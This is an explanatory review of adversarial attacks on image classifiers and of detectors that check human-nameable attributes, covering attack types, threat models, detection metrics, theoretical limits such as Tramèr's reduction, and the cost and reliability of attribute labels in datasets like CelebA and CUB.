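# Choosing interpretable attributes for detecting adversarial inputs, and whether the detectors transfer

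## Adversarial inputs, detectors and attributes

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, usually while people see no relevant change. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Some defences try to make the classifier harder to fool. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a procedure that classifies each input as adversarial or benign.

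Some detectors rely on attributes, which are properties of an input that a person can name and check, such as a nose, a wheel or stripes. Some papers call them concepts. The idea is that a photograph labeled "bird" by a network should contain evidence for that label, such as a beak and wings, and that an attack produces the label without that evidence. Whether this works in practice depends on which attributes the designers choose, and on whether a detector built with one set of images and attacks still works on another.

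### Small perturbations and visible patches

The best-known adversarial input comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, change its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

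Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes to an image can fool a classifier. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though each pixel value changes only by ε. With 150,000 pixel values and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 1,050 times the average size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

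Attackers of this kind can change an image only within a set limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an altered version z of an image x with correct class c as adversarial if the classifier's top class for z is not c and the distance d(x, z) is at most the limit ε. The usual distances are the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). Attacks can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance.

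In a patch attack, the change does not have to be faint. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. The sticker is plainly visible, but a bystander might well take it for art.

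Faint perturbations and patches affect attributes differently. A faintly perturbed image of a panda still shows its ears and the black fur around its eyes, and a person could list them. An adversarial patch can cover the parts that a detector checks, as adversarial glasses do in face recognition, or add something new to the scene.

Five attack names recur throughout this literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the panda attack: one step that moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error.
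- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller FGSM steps and clips the total change to the same limit.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes repeated steps, often from a random starting point, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever it strays out.
- C&W, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), is an optimisation that looks for the smallest change that yields the wanted label.
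- AutoAttack is a fixed battery of four attacks: two PGD variants that choose their own step size, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs.

Attacks differ considerably in strength, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in almost every case. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. But all four of its component attacks target only the classifier, so an AutoAttack result for a detector applies only to an attacker who does not take the detector into account.

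### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). A zero-knowledge attacker crafts images against the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker has the classifier and knows the type of detector, but does not have the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on other data and attack it, hoping that the images also get past the real detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and searches for an image that fools the classifier and looks benign to the detector. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack.

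The more common terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" can mislead here, because papers differ on whether they cover the attacker's knowledge of the defence or only of the classifier. *UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier but no information about the defence, which is the zero-knowledge case. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) defines "white-box" as full knowledge of the target model. Under that definition, a detector can perform well against "white-box" attackers who don't know it exists.

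Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors. Six were much less effective than believed even when the attacker was unaware of the detector, and an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector evaded all ten. None of the ten checked attributes that people can name, so the result doesn't show whether attribute-based detectors would fail too. It is still a good reason to check what the researchers assumed the attacker knew in each experiment with such detectors.

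### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Many detectors give each input a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

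The AUC (area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two adversarial images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

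A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no adversarial images at a low false positive rate. If 5% of benign images score above every adversarial image and the other 95% score below every one, the AUC is 0.95, but the detector misses every adversarial image at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 5%.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a fairly low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) reports a detection rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 9.91% for a face-recognition detector. If a service received 10,000 images, 10 of them adversarial, this detector would catch about 9 of the 10. It would also flag roughly 10% of the 9,990 benign images, or about 999, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

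If a share p of the inputs is adversarial, and a detector has detection rate D and false positive rate F, the share of its alarms that are real is p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F). On a test set that is half adversarial, the same detector looks excellent, with 4,700 real alarms and 500 false ones. For the service with 10 attacks in 10,000 images, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate from 94% to 100% would hardly help.

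### Attributes, probes and concept activation vectors

We can look for an attribute in the image itself or inside the classifier. A separate network, trained to find attributes such as wheels or beaks, can search the image's pixels. Inside the classifier, each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to predict whether an attribute is present.

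A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of an attribute from other examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find a CAV for stripes, for example, they fit a linear classifier that separates the layer's activations for photographs of striped things from those for random photographs, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. The CAV therefore also depends on which random photographs they use.

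One can use a CAV to test whether an attribute is present in an image and whether the network's answer relies on it. These can differ, since stripes can be plainly present in a photograph and make no difference to the label. Presence is measured by how far the activations lie along the vector. To measure reliance, Kim and colleagues take the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of a class score with respect to the activations. The result is the rate at which, for example, the "zebra" score rises as the activations move towards "striped".

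A concept's TCAV score for a class is the share of that class's images for which a small step toward the concept in the network's activations raises the class's output. An appendix to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* suggests flagging possible attacks by comparing the scores of suspicious images with the usual distribution of scores. Each score summarises a set of images, so this method suits a suspicious batch better than a single upload.

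Later detectors use attributes in three ways. AmI, by Tao and colleagues, strengthens the neurons tied to facial attributes, weakens the others, and flags the image if the network's prediction changes to a different person. Freitas and colleagues compare the parts found in the image with those expected of the predicted class, so an image classified as a bird is flagged if it contains wheels, a frame and pedals. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores a list of attributes from the classifier's activations, computes the entropy of the scores (a measure of how uncertain they are), and passes it to a second classifier, which is a simple threshold.

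AmI comes closest to testing reliance, because it alters neurons and checks whether the answer changes. But an alarm does not establish that the answer was wrong. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) points out that the method flags disagreement between the original and altered networks, and that both may be mistaken. UnMask and the entropy detector measure the presence of attributes, so the case for them also depends on the assumption that an attack which changes the label leaves a mismatch or some confusion among the attributes.

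### Four kinds of transfer

In this field, "transfer" often refers to attacks, meaning that an adversarial example made for one network frequently fools another. A detector transfers if it still works, unchanged, when the test conditions change. The benign data, the attack, the dataset or its classes, or the protected network can change, and a detector that works after one of these changes may not work after another.

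Running a detector on new benign images tests only its false positive rate. Tao and colleagues ran AmI on 1,000 images from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs they had not used to build the detector. AmI wrongly flagged 8.97% of them as adversarial, compared with 9.91% of the benign images in the original dataset. Tao and colleagues report no detection rate for CelebA.

A held-out attack is one that the designers did not use to build or tune the detector. A detector may fail on such an attack if it has learned only features specific to one attack method. Carlini and Wagner re-implemented a detector that uses the outputs of a network's inner layers and found that it caught FGSM images reliably but did far worse on C&W images. A second detector, which its designers had tested on an older attack, failed against C&W even after retraining on C&W examples. So some attacks are harder to detect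 even when the detector has been trained on them.

Cross-dataset transfer is harder because the benign and adversarial images both change, and often the classes do too. One detector in the same survey separated adversarial from benign images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by looking at statistical components that contribute little to natural images. Those components were mostly concentrated on the border pixels, which are almost always blank in MNIST and which attacks tend to alter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial and benign images no longer differed in these components.

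Attribute scores can shift between datasets too. Ding and colleagues report an AUC of 0.974 on CelebA and 0.948 on ImageNet for the same type of network, with FGSM as the only attack. At the layer they use for detection, the attack raises average entropy from 0.223 to 0.379 on CelebA, but only from 0.198 to 0.213 on ImageNet. A threshold of about 0.30, halfway between the CelebA averages, would be well above the average for attacked ImageNet images. Each AUC is calculated within one dataset, so it doesn't measure whether a threshold transfers to the other.

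A detector may not transfer to a new dataset even if its attributes remain recognisable there. Tao and colleagues trained probes on one face dataset and tested them on another with different people. Accuracy fell from 94% to 87% for the left eye and from 98.5% to 97.5% for the nose. These figures measure how well the probes find eyes and noses, which is necessary for catching attacks on the second dataset, but not how many attacks the detector would catch.

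A CAV or a set of neurons belongs to one layer of one trained model, so designers must find it again for a new network. The neurons tied to the nose in one face recogniser, for example, have no counterpart at the same position in another, though Tao and colleagues note that designers can reuse the annotated images to find them. A part detector that reads pixels, as in UnMask, can be used unchanged with a different classifier as long as the classes stay the same. A new class needs its own list of expected parts, and the detector may have to learn to find new parts.

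## The theory of why attributes might expose an attack

The case for flagging a bicycle labelled "bird" because it has wheels and pedals is an argument in four steps:

1. On benign images, the classifier's answers rest largely on attributes that people can see.
2. The attack leaves those attributes in the image.
3. The detector still reads them correctly.
4. The attributes therefore conflict with the label that the attack produced.

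Each step requires something of the chosen attributes, and has to hold again when the images change.

| Step | What it requires of the attributes | What must hold again on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Benign answers rest on visible attributes | The classifier uses them, or correct answers at least go along with them | The new photographs show them, and the classifier's answers still depend on them |
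| The attack leaves them intact | An attacker cannot easily remove, cover or replace them | They are as large and as visible as before |
| The detector reads them correctly | Small changes to the image do not disturb the reading | The detector recognises them in the new images, benign and attacked |
| They conflict with the false label | They differ between the true class and the false one | The new classes differ in them too |

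The last row can fail even if everything else works. In the list of parts that Freitas and colleagues use, buses and cars share doors, mirrors and licence plates, so these parts cannot expose a bus labelled "car".

### Do classifiers rely on visible attributes?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known reason to doubt it. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. The number might measure how furry the image looks, or something that no person would notice. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to mean zero and variance one, they define three terms:

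- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over images. The feature then correlates with the correct label.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum runs over every change δ that the attacker may make. The correlation survives the worst change to each image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but does not meet the robustness condition for any γ ≥ 0.

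For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.5 on benign images. If an attacker can lower it by 0.2 on every image, the average is still 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.7, the average falls to −0.2, and the feature now points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it is robust. If a faint pattern predicts "cat" as well as ears do, nothing in training makes the classifier rely on the ears instead.

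To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each training photograph in CIFAR-10 until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they picked the false classes at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave each class one fixed replacement, so the visible attributes consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

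So a network can learn a lot from patterns that people do not see. The experiments do not show what share of an ordinary network's decisions depends on these patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models use them, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

Non-robust features cause false alarms in detectors, such as AmI, that test whether a network relies on the chosen attributes. If the network recognised a benign face partly from a faint pattern outside those attributes, weakening the neurons not tied to the attributes can change a correct answer.

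A detector that checks only whether attributes are present is less prone to this problem. Freitas and colleagues let the classifier use every useful feature, to keep it accurate, and restrict only the detector to robust ones. If the classifier recognises a bird from a pattern in its feathers, the detector doesn't flag the image as long as the beak and wings are visible. False alarms occur when the parts are hidden or too small to find but the classifier still gets the answer right.

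Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, give a rough idea of how often benign answers depend on non-robust features. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses attacked images and makes the network depend less on non-robust features. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the photographs, and only the robust one was right on 4.3%. With other robust versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the share that only the ordinary network got right ranged from 7.6% to 21.0%. A reliance test that flagged all of the 10.0% would have a false positive rate of at least 10%.

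The 4.3% are photographs that nobody attacked, but non-robust features may still have caused the ordinary network to mislabel them. A detector that identifies the parts correctly may flag such an image because the parts conflict with the label. This counts as a false positive, even though the label is wrong.

Disagreement between two networks is only indirect evidence about the features they use. Zhang and colleagues also removed fine detail from the images, and the ordinary network then got 31.8% of the second group right. But that group contains only images it had got wrong, so any change to the images could only raise its score. Cropping 2% at the edges took about a third of the images out of the group, but others replaced them, so the total hardly changed. If these images do cause false alarms, designers can't fix the problem by finding and removing the bad photographs.

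### Attacks that change the attributes

The second step is most doubtful for patches, which can cover the attributes. Liu and colleagues write a patch attack as x* = x₀⊙(1 − m) + v⊙m, where x₀ is the original image, v is the attacker's pattern, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask m is 1 where the attacker overwrites the image and 0 elsewhere. The patch leaves an attribute unchanged if m is 0 at all of the attribute's pixels. Attributes spread over the whole object, or several attributes in different places, are therefore better choices than a single small part such as the eyes.

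An attacker can also edit an attribute directly, for instance by changing the hair in a portrait while keeping the person recognisable. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) go further. They generate new images of the same object, such as one particular corgi, in other poses, viewpoints and surroundings, and look for ones the classifier mislabels. They report higher success rates than for attacks tied to a single image, which they attribute to a wider range of images overlapping more with those the classifier assigns to the false class. They attacked classifiers, so their results don't show how well an attribute detector would perform.

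These images preserve the category, but they don't necessarily show any particular set of parts. A dog seen from behind shows legs and a tail, which birds also have. If an attack makes the classifier label this image "bird", a detector that accepts any two bird parts will miss it. Requiring a beak would catch the attack, but would also flag benign photographs of birds seen from behind. Both the detection rate and the false positive rate could therefore change on a dataset with the same classes but different camera angles.

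### Can the detector still read the attributes?

Freitas and colleagues argue that an attacker can change a label by subtly altering pixels, but would find it much harder to change all the parts at once. This is plausible, but the attackers in their tests did not know about the detector, so they had no reason to try to change the parts.

The part detector is itself a neural network, so it may also have learned non-robust features. Freitas and colleagues train it on outlines of parts so that it learns features people would recognise, but results from Crawford and colleagues suggest that choosing the training data carefully is not enough. They used a method from Ilyas and colleagues to make a version of CIFAR-10 containing mainly the features that a robust network uses, then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. Under attacks that changed pixels by up to 8/255 of their range, the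 new network's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new network had reverted to using non-robust features, because features depend on how a network processes an image as well as on what the image contains. By the same reasoning, outlining every wheel in the training set doesn't ensure that a detector will recognise wheels by their shape.

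An attack on the classifier may also mislead a separate attribute detector by accident. According to Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so an adversarial example for one often fools another. Crawford and colleagues add that some attacks exploit a blind spot of one trained network, which they call an adversarial bug. To tell these cases apart, they attacked one network and checked the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting point. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the other four. At 8/255, this was true of only 0.2%. A separate attribute detector is probably safest against adversarial bugs, and so against very small perturbations, where these bugs are more common.

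Probes and CAVs have a further weakness, because they read attributes from the activations of the network under attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, reads 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The directions for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, and a reading along the direction v_j of feature j gives

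a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where a_j is the feature's own activation and the sum runs over all the other features. Natural images activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate combinations that natural images never produce. If ten other features each have an activation of 1 and an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "wing", they add 1 to the wing reading without any wing in the picture.

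*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence. Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of a class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, but the network's set spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 available, and most of it looks like noise to people. A set that fills nearly the whole space comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. In a simplified model with elliptical sets, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension grows. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

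This may apply to attribute detectors too. Salvatore and colleagues found similarly large sets for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text and could therefore score attributes without training on labelled examples. For text such as "a photo of a bedroom", the matching inputs spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a string of random letters gave about the same result. They tested only whole objects and scenes, so whether an attribute such as "beak" or "wheel" behaves the same way would have to be measured.

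### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that applies to any choice of attributes. He treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

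Suppose such a system fails on at most a share β of images at distance ε. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and fails on at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search within distance ε/2 of the input for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

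If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search will succeed because x is within range and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the system gives the correct label to every image it accepts within that distance. The radius is halved because the attacker's change and the search can each use up to half of ε.

The search may be far too slow to run when the detector is a neural network, so this isn't a practical way to build robust classifiers. Tramèr argues that the result should still make us suspicious of strong claims about detectors, because the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation. He also proves the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 gives an equally slow detector at ε.

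He then applied the result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported figures implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies that a classifier could reach 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke many of them. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. One such detector has a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a pixel change of 8/255, close to the 39% guaranteed for a comparable classifier at 4/255.

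The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies whether the detector checks beaks, stripes or pixel statistics. Choosing better attributes therefore can't make worst-case detection much easier than robust classification, and can help only if it makes both easier. This is possible in principle, because attribute labels are additional data that would also benefit the classifier Tramèr constructs.

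Tramèr converts published figures by adding the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For AmI, the figures in the previous section give 9.91% + 6%, or about 16%, plus the face recogniser's ordinary error. If these figures held against every attack within some distance ε, they would imply that a face recogniser exists with robust accuracy of about 84%, less that ordinary error, at ε/2. This conclusion doesn't follow if the figures hold only for attackers who don't know about AmI.

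The theorem does not cover patches either, because it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not obey it.

### When extra attributes help

Designers can combine several attribute predictors with rules written by experts. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) proposes that an attack on some of the models in such a system will probably break a logical relation between their outputs, which would expose the attack. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, work out when the combination is more accurate than the main classifier alone. Their system, KEMLP, corrects the label instead of flagging the input, but the analysis also helps in choosing attributes for a detector.

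KEMLP has two kinds of rule. A permissive rule uses an attribute that is sufficient for the class (a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign). A preventative rule uses one that is necessary (a stop sign is an octagon). Each attribute predictor has a truth rate a and a false rate b. For the word STOP, a is the share of stop signs on which the predictor finds the word, and b is the share of other signs on which it wrongly finds it. For the octagon, a is the share of other signs on which the predictor finds no octagon, and b is the share of stop signs on which it misses the octagon.

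KEMLP adds up weighted votes from the predictors and the main classifier. The best weight for a predictor is at least ln[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)], where a is its lowest truth rate and b its highest false rate across benign and adversarial inputs. Rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give a minimum weight of 4.4, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.8. The guaranteed weight is therefore small for an attribute that is easy to read in benign images but unreliable under attack.

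In the simplest case, there are n predictors of each kind with the same rates, the classes are equally common, and the main classifier is right on every benign input and wrong on every adversarial one. Gürel and colleagues prove that overall accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(a − b)²).

With a − b = 0.5 and five predictors of each kind, this guarantees about 92%. With a − b = 0.1, the same guarantee takes 125 of each kind, so a few attributes that the system can read reliably are more useful than a long list of doubtful ones.

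They also give a more general condition under which KEMLP beats the main classifier. It uses the main classifier's accuracy minus ½, plus the truth rates of one kind of predictor, minus the false rates of the other kind, all divided by n + 1. This is calculated both ways round, and the smaller result must exceed √(4/(n + 1) · ln(1/(1 − A))) for benign and adversarial inputs separately, where A is the main classifier's accuracy over both together. As A approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, since nothing can improve on a perfect classifier. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If half the inputs are adversarial and a − b = 0.5, the simplest case above needs 14 predictors of each kind to meet it, although the earlier formula guarantees an improvement with two.

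A detector's false-positive rate depends on both how many attributes it uses and how it combines them. Suppose it flags an image whenever its part detector fails to find any of ten necessary parts, and the part detector overlooks each part in 5% of benign images. If these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of benign images. Weighted voting avoids this because one missing part cannot decide the result unless its weight is very large.

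All of these guarantees assume that the predictors err independently, given the true class and whether the input is benign or adversarial. This is hard to justify if the predictors learned similar non-robust features, because one perturbation could then mislead many of them together, and ten predictors that fail on the same images are little better than one. Predictors are more likely to fail separately if their attributes are read in different ways, such as colour, outline and lettering. The truth and false rates are also specific to a dataset, so designers need to measure them again on a new one.

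Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of traffic sign. Under physical attacks on stop signs, it raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5% and kept 100% accuracy on benign signs. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were only about 40 test images. Under the strongest L∞ attack, accuracy rose from 3.6% to only 26.1%. In both tests, the attacker had full access to the main classifier but did not target the attribute predictors. Gürel and colleagues also report gains against attacks made using an imitation of the whole pipeline, but an attacker with full access to every predictor would be a harder test.

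## How attributes are chosen and what the labels cost

KEMLP's guarantees depend on how reliably its models predict each attribute, and so on which attributes the designers choose. The four common ways to choose attributes differ in who decides, what people have to label and what those people need to know.

| Way of choosing | Who decides | What people must label | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
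| An expert names the attributes | The expert | Examples of each attribute, or its place in each image | Which attributes belong to each class, and how to recognise them |
| Designers take them from an annotated dataset | Mostly whoever designed the dataset | Nothing new, if the dataset covers the right classes | Whether the existing labels suit the task |
| An algorithm clusters pieces of images | The algorithm proposes, and people keep or reject | The class of each image, then the meaning of each cluster | Enough to recognise what a cluster shows |
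| A language model lists them as text | The model proposes, and people edit the list | A sample of images, to check the list | Enough to notice a plausible mistake |

### Attributes named by an expert

Almost anyone knows faces, road signs and everyday objects well enough to choose attributes for them. Tao and colleagues chose parts of the face, and seem to have needed only ten annotated images to find the matching neurons.

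In medicine, a specialist has to identify the attributes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* includes a case study of a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. Doctors grade these images by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. People without medical training can label glasses in a portrait, but they are unlikely to recognise these signs.

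The specialist also has to know which signs are necessary for a grade and which are only typical. Laser scars are typical of severe disease, but treatment causes them, so a newly diagnosed patient may have none. A detector that required them would flag that patient's image as adversarial.

Even a medically correct list of attributes may not match how the network behaves. The retinopathy network often graded mild cases as moderate, and its output for the mild grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that is more common in moderate cases. The one doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted the network to give this sign less weight. A detector built on her list could flag many of the misgraded images. These would be false positives because the images are not adversarial, but she would probably want to see them.

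### Attributes taken from annotated datasets

Designers can avoid most of this work by using an already annotated dataset. The best-known one for faces is CelebA. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) says a professional labelling company marked every image with five facial points and 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "pointy nose". *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller description, in which the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. They would have assigned an average of about 160,000 attribute labels each.

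Caltech distributes CUB-200-2011, a bird dataset usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011) describes how several users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the images and annotations. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), in *Detect What You Can*, created PASCAL-Part by outlining heads, torsos, legs and other animal parts in an existing photo collection. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, later merged it with four other datasets to make Broden, the usual source of labelled concepts for general photographs.

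| Dataset | Images | Attributes | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 celebrity photographs | 40 yes-or-no attributes | A labelling company, reportedly with 50 annotators |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | 312 yes-or-no attributes and 15 part locations | Mechanical Turk users filtered the annotations |
| PASCAL-Part | 10,103 in Broden's Pascal portion | Outlines of object parts | Chen and colleagues |
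| Broden | Over 60,000 | 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes | The makers of the source datasets, with colours added by software |

Many concepts on Broden's long list have few examples, which makes the list less useful. On average, a part has 854 images, a texture has 140 and a scene has 38. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) left out every concept with fewer than 1,000 examples, which left only about 200. *Net2Vec* (2018) had outlines for only 682 of the 1,189 concepts it used, because scenes and textures have labels only for whole images. Bau and colleagues also merged related labels. For example, "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg", so a detector that learns only "leg" can't use it to tell a cat from a dog.

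If no dataset covers the classes, designers have to pay for labels. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) reports paying Mechanical Turk workers 1.2 cents per judgment to assess 13,000 synthetic faces on eight attributes, with five judgments per attribute for each face. The 520,000 judgments cost about $6,240. The workers earned $10 to $15 an hour, so each judgment took roughly three or four seconds. At the same price, labelling all of CelebA once would cost about $97,000, and collecting five judgments per label would cost about $486,000. Tracing the outline of a wheel takes longer than answering a yes-or-no question, so a dataset of object parts would cost more per label.

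Paid crowds also have limits when the subject is specialised. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) built a dataset of 48,562 North American bird photographs with the help of volunteers who know birds. The volunteers were significantly more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers and worked for free. This works for birds because many people enjoy identifying them, but few people examine retinal images as a hobby.

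CUB also causes a problem for transfer tests. Caltech warns that some CUB photographs are in ImageNet too, so a network trained on ImageNet may be tested on images that were in its training data.

### How reliable the labels are

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA faces with all 40 attributes. The two agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes. They disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed on 286 for "big nose", and on 490 for "pointy nose" and 512 for "high cheekbones", which is close to the 500 expected if both had labelled by tossing coins.

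The presence of a nose is therefore a safer attribute for a detector than its pointiness. The people who labelled CelebA had the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images in which both showed the same photograph of a face, edited differently. CelebA's labels differed on "pointy nose" in 860 of these pairs and on eyeglasses in 10.

Published labels can be wrong even for attributes that people agree on. Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's labels for the 12 consistent attributes and found that the label was wrong for 57.4% of the images marked "goatee" and 43.4% of those marked "bald". For both attributes, fewer than 1% of the unmarked images were mislabeled. For eyeglasses, the error rates were 3.0% for marked images and 0.4% for unmarked ones. Some errors may come from differing definitions, such as whether stubble counts as a beard, or from annotators seeing the whole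 photograph while Wu and colleagues saw only the face. Still, if a probe were trained on CelebA's "goatee" images, more than half of them would probably show no goatee.

*MAAD-Face* (2020) reports higher accuracy for CelebA's labels. Three people checked 50 marked and 50 unmarked images for each of the 40 attributes. The labels were more than 90% correct for 14 attributes and less than 70% correct for only two. The results differ partly because this test averages over marked and unmarked images, which hides errors that occur mainly in one group. At the error rates reported by Wu and colleagues, the "goatee" labels would be about 71% correct on such a test.

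Correcting the labels takes a lot of manual work, even with software to help. Wu and colleagues cleaned the labels for a single attribute, "mouth slightly open". They trained several classifiers on a hand-labelled subset, accepted the labels on which the classifiers agreed if a manual check found few errors, and labelled difficult images by hand. They aimed for an error rate below 5% and had to label 60,858 images themselves, or 30% of the dataset.

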